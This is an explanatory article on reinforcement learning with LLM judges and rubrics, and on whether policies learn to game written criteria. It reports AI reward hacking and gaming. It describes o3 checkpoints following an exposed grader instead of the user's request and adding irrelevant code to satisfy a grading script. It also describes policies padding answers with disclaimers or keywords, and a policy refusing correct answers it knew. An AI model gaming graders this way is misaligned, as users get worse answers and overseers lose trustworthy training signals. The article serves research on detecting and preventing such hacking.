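# Can AI models game reasoning judges by writing to their stated criteria?

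## How a judge's written criteria become a training reward

Developers finish training most large language models with reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy, writes answers to prompts, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring kinds of answers more likely. In 2026 the scorer is often a second language model, called a judge, which often works from written criteria for a good answer.

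Those criteria might give the policy a target it can hit without doing the task well. But they might also tie the reward to specific things an answer has to do, which leaves less room for cheating than a vague overall impression would. Three separate questions are easy to confuse: whether the judge applies its criteria correctly, whether the criteria capture what people want, and whether exploiting them requires knowledge of them.

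### Kinds of judge

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward without judging quality, by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running code against tests. This doesn't work for a question about a worrying rash, because two good answers may share hardly a sentence and a bad one may look much like either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks non-verifiable, because nobody can check the output's quality directly. People can still say which of two answers they prefer, but a training run produces far more answers than people can read, so developers automate that judgement.

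For years the standard tool was a scalar reward model, which returns a single number for an answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built theirs from GPT-3 models with an extra output for that number. Such a model learns from pairs of answers in which the preferred one is labeled. It is given no written criteria and produces no text.

The newer kind of judge reads the prompt and the answer and writes its verdict as text. A non-reasoning judge gives the verdict immediately, while a reasoning judge first writes out a chain of thought. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained both kinds from the same family of open models, Qwen3, to score answers from 0 to 9. Their non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. Their reasoning judges learned to imitate both the reasoning and the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and were then trained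 further with reinforcement learning. The reasoning takes a lot of compute. During policy training, the reasoning judge used as many machines as the policy did.

Reasoning is separate from having a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that often applies to only one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a judge that received only the question and the answer with one that also received a rubric for that question. Both had to reply with just a rating from 1 to 10, so neither wrote out any reasoning. The judges of Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote out their reasoning but had no rubric. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a judge that does both. It explains how the answers fare on each rubric item, adds an overall justification, and then picks the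 better answer.

Even a judge without a rubric usually has stated criteria. Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote a scoring prompt that applies the same rules to every question, covering precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. They added a rule against answers written to win high scores because policies in their early runs kept producing them.

A judge can also write its own criteria as it reasons. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM to write principles for each question, then critique the answers under those principles, and then give a score from 1 to 10. The principles can change when the judge evaluates the same answers again.

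All of this wording makes up the stated criteria. The applied criteria are the features of an answer that actually move the score, and they may differ from the stated ones. A judge instructed to reward accuracy may still give higher marks to longer answers. Gunjal and colleagues write that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up length and formatting quirks. Giving a model a list of criteria does not by itself remove such habits.

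### From verdicts to one number

Reinforcement learning of the usual kind needs one number per answer, so a rubric's separate verdicts have to become a single score. The rule for doing this is the aggregation. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues call explicit, a judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, yes or no, and then

reward = (sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria) ÷ (sum of all the weights).

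The division puts scores from long and short rubrics on the same scale, from 0 to 1. The same formula covers a maths problem with an answer key, which has one criterion, "matches the known answer", with a weight of 1. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes adding up points this way as common practice.

Suppose a person reports chest pain. The rubric has one urgent item, "tells them to call emergency services", with a weight of 5. It also has four easy items with a weight of 2 each, for a total of 13: advises rest, advises fluids, suggests a follow-up appointment, and includes a disclaimer that this is no substitute for a doctor. An answer that gives only the urgent advice scores 5/13, or 0.38, while one that covers the four easy items but never mentions emergency services scores 8/13, or 0.62. The judge has applied the rubric correctly in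 both cases, and each item is defensible on its own.

The numbers are invented, but real weights can have the same effect. For explicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3, so four optional criteria outweigh one essential criterion by 1.2 to 1.0.

One of their published rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Stating the dose is an essential criterion, but an answer that left it out and met every other criterion would still score 4.3 of 5.3 points, or 0.81. They told the model that drafted the medical rubrics that a response is invalid if it lacks an essential item, but the weighted sum can only deduct points for the omission.

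Some rubrics also list faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a form of the reward in which each fault has a negative weight, and an answer that avoids the fault earns the weight's absolute value. If "tells them to wait until tomorrow" were added to the chest-pain rubric at −3, a blank answer would score 3/16, or 0.19, because it avoids that fault.

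### One training step

Most of the experiments on judges and rubrics use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 for Gunjal and colleagues, 8 for Liu, Yu and colleagues), and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the others in the group.

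Take a group of four answers to the chest-pain question. Their average reward is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.16.

| Answer | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency advice only | 5 | 0.38 | −0.73 |
| All four easy items, no emergency advice | 8 | 0.62 | +0.73 |
| Rest and fluids only | 4 | 0.31 | −1.21 |
| Emergency advice, follow-up and disclaimer | 9 | 0.69 | +1.21 |

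The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces the disclaimer and the emergency advice in the last answer equally. A clipping rule keeps each update small, and *DeepSeekMath* adds a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model. The cycle then repeats with new answers.

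In this group the policy learns to write more like the second answer, which could get someone killed, and less like the first, which could save them. It also learns to write more like the fourth, which is decent. An answer with all five items would be good and would score a perfect 1, but whether training produces one depends on which answers the policy samples. If none of them mentions emergency services, the comparison can't push the policy towards doing so, however heavily the rubric weights that item.

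Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving more weight to prompts whose answers score nearly alike, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Four answers scored a hundredth of a point apart produce advantages as large as four answers spread across the whole scale. If a judge scores one phrasing slightly higher, perhaps by accident, and the answers are otherwise equal, that small difference can therefore affect training as strongly as a large one would.

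The policy normally receives only a score from the judge, not the rubric, the verdicts on individual criteria or the judge's reasoning. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their policy had only the prompt during training, and that they gave it the rubric only afterwards, for a diagnostic test. A policy can therefore learn to write to the criteria without ever receiving them. Answers that happened to contain a disclaimer scored better than those without one, so disclaimers became more common over many updates. This process doesn't require the policy to infer what a grader of medical advice would reward, though it may also be able to do that.

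### Three ways to score well and answer badly

Reward hacking means raising the reward while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. It doesn't require intent. A policy that switches from "call emergency services now" to four pieces of easy advice raises its reward from 0.38 to 0.62 but makes its answer much worse. A rising reward doesn't prove hacking, though. If the policy then adds the emergency advice to the easy items, its reward rises from 0.62 to 1 and its answer improves too.

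In the first of these cases, the problem is how the scores were combined. The judge was right on every item, and the list included the most important one, but adding up the scores let four minor items outweigh it.

The judge may also credit a criterion that the answer does not meet. Suppose the answer contains the four easy items and the sentence "chest pain can sometimes be serious". A lenient judge might count that sentence as telling the person to call emergency services, which would raise the reward from 0.62 to 1. This is a judge error, and a stricter judge would fix it without any change to the rubric.

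Suppose the answer meets all five criteria but also says that pain spreading to the left arm usually comes from a pulled muscle. That is false and dangerous, but no criterion covers false reassurance, so a judge that applies the list perfectly still awards a 1. This is a rubric gap, meaning that the criteria leave out something that matters, and a stricter judge would not fix it.

The distinction between judge error and rubric gaps comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who call them verifier failure and rubric-design limitations. They test for judge error by having stronger models re-grade the same answers on the same rubric, and for rubric gaps by having strong judges choose the better answer overall without a rubric. A stronger model or panel used this way is a reference judge, while the training judge is the one whose scores the policy learns from. Reference judges are still language models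 and make errors too, and Mahmoud and colleagues say they do not treat their panel as ground truth.

### The rise and fall under a learned reward

The practice of checking a policy with a second, better scorer goes back to Gao and colleagues, who wanted to know how far one can optimize a policy against an imperfect reward before it stops helping. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

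The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold score fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from where they started. The coefficient α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's flaws eat into it. Differentiating gives a peak at log d = α/β − 1. Past that point further training makes the policy worse by the gold standard. For reinforcement learning α stayed about the same whatever the size of the proxy, so the better results with larger proxies come from a smaller β, which puts the peak further out and higher up.

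A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial model, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. In that setting, at least, a more capable policy did not exploit the reward model more. A penalty on drifting from the initial model worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

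"True quality" in this experiment is the score given by one reward model, and the proxies were trained on that model's labels, without the disagreements and mistakes of human labellers. The rise and fall in true quality has still become the standard picture. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the fall, where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. "Reward hacking" is broader, since it also covers a policy whose quality has stopped improving while its reward keeps rising. None of the reward models in these 2022 experiments generated text or scored against a list of criteria, so the curve alone doesn't show how written criteria would change it.

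### How rubrics became rewards

Rubrics were first used to evaluate finished models. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were used for evaluation in the years up to 2023, then to guide alignment, and then directly as reward signals in 2025 and 2026. A large example of the older use is HealthBench, a medical test for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations.

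In July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, used such lists for training. They had language models draft a rubric from a reference answer for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of seven or eight criteria per question. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric-trained model did up to 31% better in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than a model trained on a 1-to-10 rating with no rubric.

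Part of the larger gain, on HealthBench, could come from skill at writing answers that gpt-4o-mini scores highly, because the same model gave the training rewards and graded the test. The gain was smaller on the multiple-choice test, which avoids this problem by using an answer key.

A second set of runs, trained and tested on HealthBench questions, helps to show where the benefit came from. The policy trained on a plain rating scored 23.9%, and the one trained on a rating against a reference answer scored 31.7%. Policies trained on rubrics scored 32.0% when the rubrics were drafted without a reference answer, 35.9% when they were drafted with one, and 34.8% when physicians wrote them. Written criteria therefore helped even when the rubric's author had no reference answer.

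The minor items also helped. Rubrics with only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for full rubrics, which is some evidence for including the easy items in the chest-pain example. Removing the importance labels did not lower the result (38.8%).

The best variant overall gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating, leaving the aggregation to the judge instead of using the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed sums offer more control but can be brittle. The explicit sum remains popular, perhaps because anyone can see where a score came from. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses the same weighted average and has its judge explain the verdict on each criterion in a written rationale.

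By 2026, developers were using the approach on large production models, and Mahmoud and colleagues had found rubric-trained policies hacking their rewards. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) name Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as systems whose technical reports point to rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though they add that developers often document these practices only in part. All four systems come from Chinese labs that publish such reports, so the list is weak evidence of how common rubrics are at labs that publish less. Developers also use reasoning judges to train production models, with or without a rubric. For tasks without a checkable answer, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using a reasoning model that compares each response with a fixed reference response and outputs its confidence that the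 new one is better.

DeepSeek went furthest, replacing conventional scalar reward models for hard-to-verify tasks with rubric-guided training data and a judge that reasons (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The policy itself is the judge, so the same network writes and grades the answers, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. DeepSeek says this makes scoring highly robust and greatly reduces the need for human labels. It also complicates the usual picture of a policy that knows its judge only through a score, because this policy is also trained to grade answers.

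## Why stated criteria might help a policy cheat, and why they might not

### The argument that criteria create a target

In 2013, *U.S. News* ranked American law schools by a published weighted sum in which selectivity counted for 25% and placing graduates in jobs for 20%. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) lists some of the ways schools raised their scores, including admitting fewer full-time students to lift the median test score and creating make-work jobs for their own graduates.

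Rubrics might invite the same behaviour. The argument has four premises: the criteria are fixed, they come as separate items, some items are much easier to satisfy than others, and optimization finds the easy ones.

A rubric normally stays the same throughout training, so a trick that satisfies an item once will keep working. Shan and Shao compare the result to overfitting. A rubric is one estimate of what a good answer needs, and the policy fits that estimate closely, including its mistakes. The reward is usually a weighted sum, so each satisfied item also adds its share to the reward regardless of the rest of the answer.

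Some rubric items are harder for a policy to satisfy than others. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and other fields, a correct triage decision may earn the same reward as a reminder to stay hydrated. The policy can't make the triage decision reliably, but it learned to write the reminder in pre-training.

If pᵢ is the probability that the policy satisfies criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight, then

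expected reward = Σ wᵢpᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ.

Measure difficulty by the amount of training, dᵢ, that it takes to raise pᵢ by some amount Δpᵢ. The reward gained per unit of difficulty is

(wᵢ ÷ Σ w) × (Δpᵢ ÷ dᵢ).

The rubric's author controls only the weights. In the chest-pain rubric, the emergency advice had 5 of the 13 points and the disclaimer had 2. Suppose a given amount of training could raise the chance of a disclaimer by 60 percentage points, or the chance of correct emergency advice by 5. The disclaimer would then add 0.092 to the expected reward, and the emergency advice 0.019. For the emergency advice to add more than the disclaimer, the author would have to give it a weight above 24.

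Yazdani and colleagues borrow a more formal definition of difficulty from the theory of exams. An answer of quality z passes an item with probability F(a(z − b)), where F is a rising S-shaped curve. The difficulty b is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing, and a measures how sharply the item separates good answers from bad ones. A rubric's points don't measure either a or b.

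Their model also shows where the target argument could fail. If the chance of passing each item depends only on quality and rises with it, then the expected reward also rises with quality, even when some items are easy to satisfy. The argument holds only if a policy can satisfy some items without improving quality, such as "includes a disclaimer".

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) calculates the gain in quality from training on a rubric item as the rise in the share of answers that satisfy the item, multiplied by the quality gap between those answers and the rest. The formula holds if training otherwise changes the policy as little as possible, which is a large assumption. For example, answers with disclaimers may be better on average before training because careful answers tend to include them, but that gap disappears once the policy adds a disclaimer to every answer.

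*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents the argument about easily satisfied items as a claim about the objective, with no proof that an optimizer will follow the incentive. To measure that incentive without any training, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore omit its most important sentence, mention a medical term and still score higher.

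### How a policy could write to criteria it never saw

The law schools could read the formula, whereas a policy normally learns about its rubric only through scores. Scores alone can be enough for it to learn to game the rubric. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) explain that secrecy is a weak defence against people too, because an evaluator's decisions reveal its rules.

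To learn a rewarded feature by trial and error, a policy only needs to produce it sometimes and have the judge score those answers above others to the same prompt. The policy may not learn features that it hardly ever produces. For this reason, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats how easily a policy discovers a judge's bias separately from how far the policy can exploit it.

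Trial and error works just as well for criteria that nobody stated. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI case in which a reward model scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models learned to mention them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a judge that was merely doubtful about one kind of answer, and the policy trained on its scores refused to give answers of that kind, including correct ones that it knew. The policy learns from the criteria the judge applies, so writing criteria down affects trial and error only by changing what the judge rewards.

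Other routes do depend on the wording. A developer can put the criteria in the prompt, or leave them where the policy will find them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes hand-picked transcripts in which training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 acted on exposed grading criteria. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but metadata exposed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model followed the grader. In another, a model found a grading script in its workspace and added an irrelevant pattern to its code because the script checked for it. These routes require access to the criteria and enough skill to act on them, but not thousands of attempts.

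A judge's written critique can also reveal its criteria to the policy. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies a loop in which one model writes, another evaluates, and the first revises. The evaluator's scores can rise while users' actual preferences stay flat or fall, even though neither model's weights change. This happened less with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and more when the writer and evaluator shared context. It requires showing the writer the critique and letting it answer again, and ordinary GRPO does neither.

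A policy related to its judge may already share the judge's preferences. The extreme case is DeepSeek-V4, where the policy grades itself. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges clearly favoured student models related to them. This is evidence of shared preferences, but it doesn't show that the students worked out any criteria, because a similarity that survived training would be enough to produce the same result.

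Exploiting public documents about graders demands the most of a model. Judge prompts, rubrics and papers about them are online, so a model may have read them, but it also has to remember what they say, recognise that it is facing such a grader, and let that belief guide its answer. Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented documents about what a grader rewards, and found that late checkpoints of o3 changed their behaviour to match. So models can act on such beliefs, at least when researchers have deliberately trained them in.

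### The case for writing criteria down

Policies also hack rewards that have no stated criteria, as they did in the 2022 experiments on overoptimization. Liu and colleagues trained policies against non-reasoning judges of four sizes, without rubrics, and every policy eventually showed severe reward hacking. An opaque judge also rewards features that are easy to produce, such as length or style, but nobody can look them up in advance.

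Explicit items also leave the judge less discretion. A judge asked whether an answer says that Canada's capital is Ottawa is much harder to sway than one asked whether the answer is good. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) told a model to draft rubrics in which each item contained the information needed to check it. Under the instructions, "The response must be accurate" was too vague, a list that only asked whether the response mentions one thing after another was a bad rubric, and the model should fail about half the items. Following those instructions would remove many of the easily satisfied items on which the target argument depends. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further by using programs to check criteria where possible and giving the judge only the context it needs for the rest.

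Liu and colleagues found some evidence that rubrics help a judge. Rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9 (100 is perfect agreement). For a judge already trained on the reference judge's scores, agreement rose only from 87.8 to 89.7. The reference judge wrote the rubrics, so part of the improvement may come from the rubrics conveying its particular scoring preferences.

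Reasoning could also help by letting the judge check claims before it scores them. If an answer calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight, a judge that writes out the multiplication can catch a misplaced decimal point that would hardly affect an overall impression. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge can also check an answer against a source passage that the policy never receives. But a reasoning judge still reads any self-description in the answer, and a policy can learn to write text that steers the judge's reasoning.

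A long list of criteria may be harder to fake than a single score. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a platform ranks restaurants by their reviews and number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food improves both numbers at once. In their model, an agent divides a limited budget of effort among actions, and the evaluator sees only the features those actions produce. The evaluator can obtain the effort it wants only if the agent can't do better by shifting that effort elsewhere. If any reasonable scoring rule can obtain that effort, some weighted sum of the features can too.

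That result implies that adding up scores is not a problem in itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats it as the problem, and replaces the sum with groups of criteria that must all hold. The disagreement may come from different assumptions. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, features improve smoothly with effort and the evaluator chooses the weights to suit the agent. But rubric items are yes-or-no, and rubric writers usually set the weights before seeing how hard each item is for the policy.

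Finally, people can read a rubric and repair it. A doctor reading the chest-pain rubric could notice that nothing forbids false reassurance and add an item that does. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an adversarial process to find and fix such defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training when the policy's errors show a need. The standard repair for a scalar reward model is to collect new human preferences, which Zhang and colleagues describe as costly and slow. However, Shan and Shao warn that revising a rubric alongside the policy can create feedback loops and cause the criteria to drift.

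### Which errors do the most damage

No judge is free of errors, with or without a rubric. Zhang and colleagues developed a theory of which ones matter most. They consider an ideal form of training, in which the trained policy's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(its probability before training) × e^(r/β),

where r is the judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They place the starting model's answers on a scale of true quality from 0 to 1, spread evenly, and let the judge's errors rearrange them. The average true quality after training is then

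∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ β(e^(1/β) − 1),

where q(u) is the true quality of answers that the judge scores at u.

The exponential gives the most weight to the answers the judge ranks highest. At β = 1, the top tenth of the judge's ranking supplies 15% of the trained policy's answers. At β = 0.1, which allows much stronger optimization, the top tenth supplies 63% and the top 40% supplies 98%, so the order of the remaining answers has little effect.

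Zhang and colleagues calculated how several patterns of judging error would affect a policy's performance. If the judge reverses the order of the best answers, performance may look acceptable early on and then collapse as the policy moves away from its starting point. If the judge ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly, performance still gets close to the best possible when the policy has moved a moderate distance. Ranking the top 40% correctly is nearly as good as ranking everything correctly. They conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from the judge failing to tell excellent answers from merely great ones.

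The formula supports the broader conclusion that a policy can end up worse than it started only if poor answers get top scores. The exponential depends on the judge's score, so giving a terrible answer the top score does more harm than giving it to a great answer instead of an excellent one. If a judge reversed only the top 10% of answers, unlimited training would leave the policy writing answers at the starting model's 90th percentile, which is still better than most of what that model wrote. The theory treats the score as a function of quality alone, so it can't represent a judge that prefers the longer of two equally good answers.

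In theory, a rubric can keep irrelevant features out of the reward, but two strong answers may satisfy every item and tie. Zhang and colleagues compared rubric scores with GPT-4.1's direct choice between two answers, counting ties as errors. Their initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% from a stronger one.

To fix this, they showed GPT-4.1 two great answers and had it add criteria for what separated them. In one medical case, the new criterion required the answer to call for urgent imaging. Four such comparisons raised the figure for the stronger model's pairs to 49.2%. When the great answers came from a wider range of models, the figure was slightly lower, at 47.9%, but training results were the best and overoptimization began later. Accuracy on the top answers therefore seems to help, but it doesn't fully explain the training results.

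### Four predictions

If stating criteria gives the policy a target, adding a rubric to the judge should make hacking worse. A fair test would keep the judge model, policy and prompts the same, and compare true quality with and without the rubric at equal gains in training reward. Worse hacking with the rubric would count against the claim that explicit items protect against hacking, while milder hacking would count against the target argument. Equal hacking would also count against the target argument, but it is harder to interpret, because a rubric may both make the judge more accurate and give the policy a target, and these effects could cancel out.

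If policies game the stated criteria, their exploits should also resemble those criteria. Shan and Shao describe policies that repeat a rubric's keywords, such as by writing "I have ensured safety" without doing the work. Adding unneeded disclaimers or naming tests without explaining them would also fit this pattern. If policies instead win with flattery or fake verdicts that no criterion mentions, they are exploiting the judge's unstated habits. If the exploits concentrate on the most precise items, precision doesn't protect the judge in the way its defenders expect. Growing answer length is ambiguous evidence, because covering more items takes more words, but judges may also score long answers higher whatever they cover.

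Policies that know the criteria should game the judge more than policies that receive only scores. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI models, gives some support for this. In METR's tests, o3 hacked 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench, where it could see the entire scoring function. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder and that the software around the model differed. The scoring functions were also code, so the result may not carry over to a judge that reads prose.

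Knowing the criteria can also lead to better work. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) argues that pupils who find learning hard learn more when they know what is on the exam, while efficient learners do better with a vaguer test. So a higher score from a policy that knows the criteria doesn't prove gaming. If quality on an independent measure also rises, that supports explicit criteria, while a fall supports the target argument. If policies with and without the criteria perform the same, that would show only that a policy doesn't need to know them, since it may find the same exploits by trial and error.

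Varying the criteria may not stop a policy from gaming them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of criteria at each training step, so that a policy can't settle on one fixed list. But in Ederer and colleagues' model, hiding the weights works only if the agent is risk-averse enough to spread its effort, and standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward regardless of risk. Averaged over the random removals, the reward is still a fixed weighted sum of the same criteria, so the policy still has an incentive to favor the ones that are easiest to satisfy.

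Any benefit would have to come from something this model leaves out, such as the rescaling of scores within each group of answers or noise that makes small exploits harder to learn. If varying the criteria doesn't help, there is less reason to think that fixed criteria are the problem. If randomly removing criteria protects better than carefully repairing a fixed list, that would weaken the case for auditing.

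## Tests of reasoning judges on fixed answers

Testing those predictions properly means training policies, which is expensive. Researchers can more cheaply test which irrelevant features affect a judge's verdict. They take answers of known quality, change one feature, such as the order of two answers or the tone of one, and check whether the verdict changes. If it does, a policy trained on that judge could learn to exploit that feature.

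### How the tests work

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges on 12 kinds of irrelevant cue. They started with pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. For most cues, a language model rewrote both answers, adding an attractive but irrelevant feature, such as a citation or a confident tone, to the worse one and removing that feature from the better one. A stronger model then rechecked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers dropped any in which it no longer preferred the better answer. For other cues, the researchers left the answers unchanged but, for example, swapped their order or told the judge that most people preferred the worse one.

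They measured the effect as

sensitivity = (verdicts right before the change and wrong after it) ÷ (verdicts right before the change).

A judge may prefer a wrong sum because it can't add, regardless of any cue. Counting only the verdicts that were initially correct excludes such cases. The tests record only the verdict, not whether the judge's explanation mentions the cue.

The measure is still quite noisy, because a judge that can hardly tell two answers apart may change its verdict after any edit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 of the 4,504 pairs, but it also went from wrong to right on 291, even though the edits were designed to favour the worse answer, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on 118, and its accuracy fell by 22 points.

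### What reasoning adds

The cleanest comparisons test the same model with its reasoning on and off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this with three small open Qwen3 models, which compared pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, from 79% to 90%. With reasoning, that model used 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation, depending on the kind of question.

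For this model, they also measured how often the verdict stayed the same after they added a cue.

| Cue | Same verdict, no reasoning | Same verdict, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Name of the supposed author | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Author's gender, race or health | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant personal detail | 89.2% | 93.8% |
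| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Much of the improvement came from questions where the judge could work out the right answer. With reasoning, consistency when the order of the answers changed rose from 76.4% to 96.4% on maths and coding questions, but stayed at 95.3% on ordinary chat. A judge that has found the error in one answer has less reason to be swayed by their order. When the cue was the author's name, reasoning slightly lowered consistency on both easy and hard chat questions.

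Subramanian (2026) made a similar comparison in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, using GPT-5.6, a much newer and stronger model. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1% and cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers from 9.7% to 1.4%. But when GPT-5.6 rated single answers for helpfulness, its ratings correlated with human ratings about as well without reasoning (0.431) as with it (0.432). Reasoning seems to help most when there is something definite to check, and many tasks that use judges as rewards have little that can be checked this way.

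Zhou and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes judges harder to sway, but they compare different models. They class Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, all from the first half of 2025, as strong reasoners. Irrelevant cues turned 10% to 12% of these models' right verdicts into wrong ones, compared with 22% for Qwen3-8B and 27% for Qwen2.5-7B. Those two are also much smaller, which could explain the difference. Kimi K2, a large model that they don't count among the reasoners, had a rate of 12.4%, about the same as o4-mini.

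Even a scalar reward model can be this robust. Nine of the 12 cues also work on judges that score one answer at a time. On those nine, the average rate, weighted by the number of test pairs, was 8.5% for Claude, 9.1% for Kimi K2, 12.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.1% for o4-mini. Two scalar models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series had a rate of 11.4%, although they have only 8 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues attribute their robustness to the large, carefully filtered set of preferences used to train them.

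The results depended on the kind of cue more than the average suggests. Putting the worse answer first turned 25% of Kimi K2's right verdicts into wrong ones, but only 8% to 10% of those of the three reasoning models. Making the worse answer longer reversed 31% of o4-mini's right verdicts and 23% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 13% of Kimi K2's.

### Rubrics compared with reasoning

Jayarao and colleagues also gave their judges rubrics, with reasoning switched off. These are the accuracies of the 4-billion-parameter model:

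| Kind of question | Neither | Rubric | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Maths and coding | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Reasoning did better than the rubric on everything except safety, where the rubric led by almost 8 points. That gap was wider for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which scored 84.5% with the rubric and 71.7% with reasoning. The smallest model scored near chance on safety whatever it was given, and the rubric made it slightly worse.

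Jayarao and colleagues explain the exception by noting that whether a refusal is right depends on a policy, which a judge cannot work out by reasoning. Their safety rubrics described what a proper refusal contains and also covered needless refusals of harmless requests. The gain from these rubrics is a reason to write criteria down, but they wrote separate rubrics for each part of the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from telling the judge which answers the benchmark labels as better.

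Subramanian's results show a similar division. Most of that study concerns decision models, which answer multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions about a text by returning probabilities instead of generating text. In the study's checklist format, the model answers six general questions about a response, such as whether every factual claim is correct, and three to six more that another model has written for that prompt. The score is the average of the answers.

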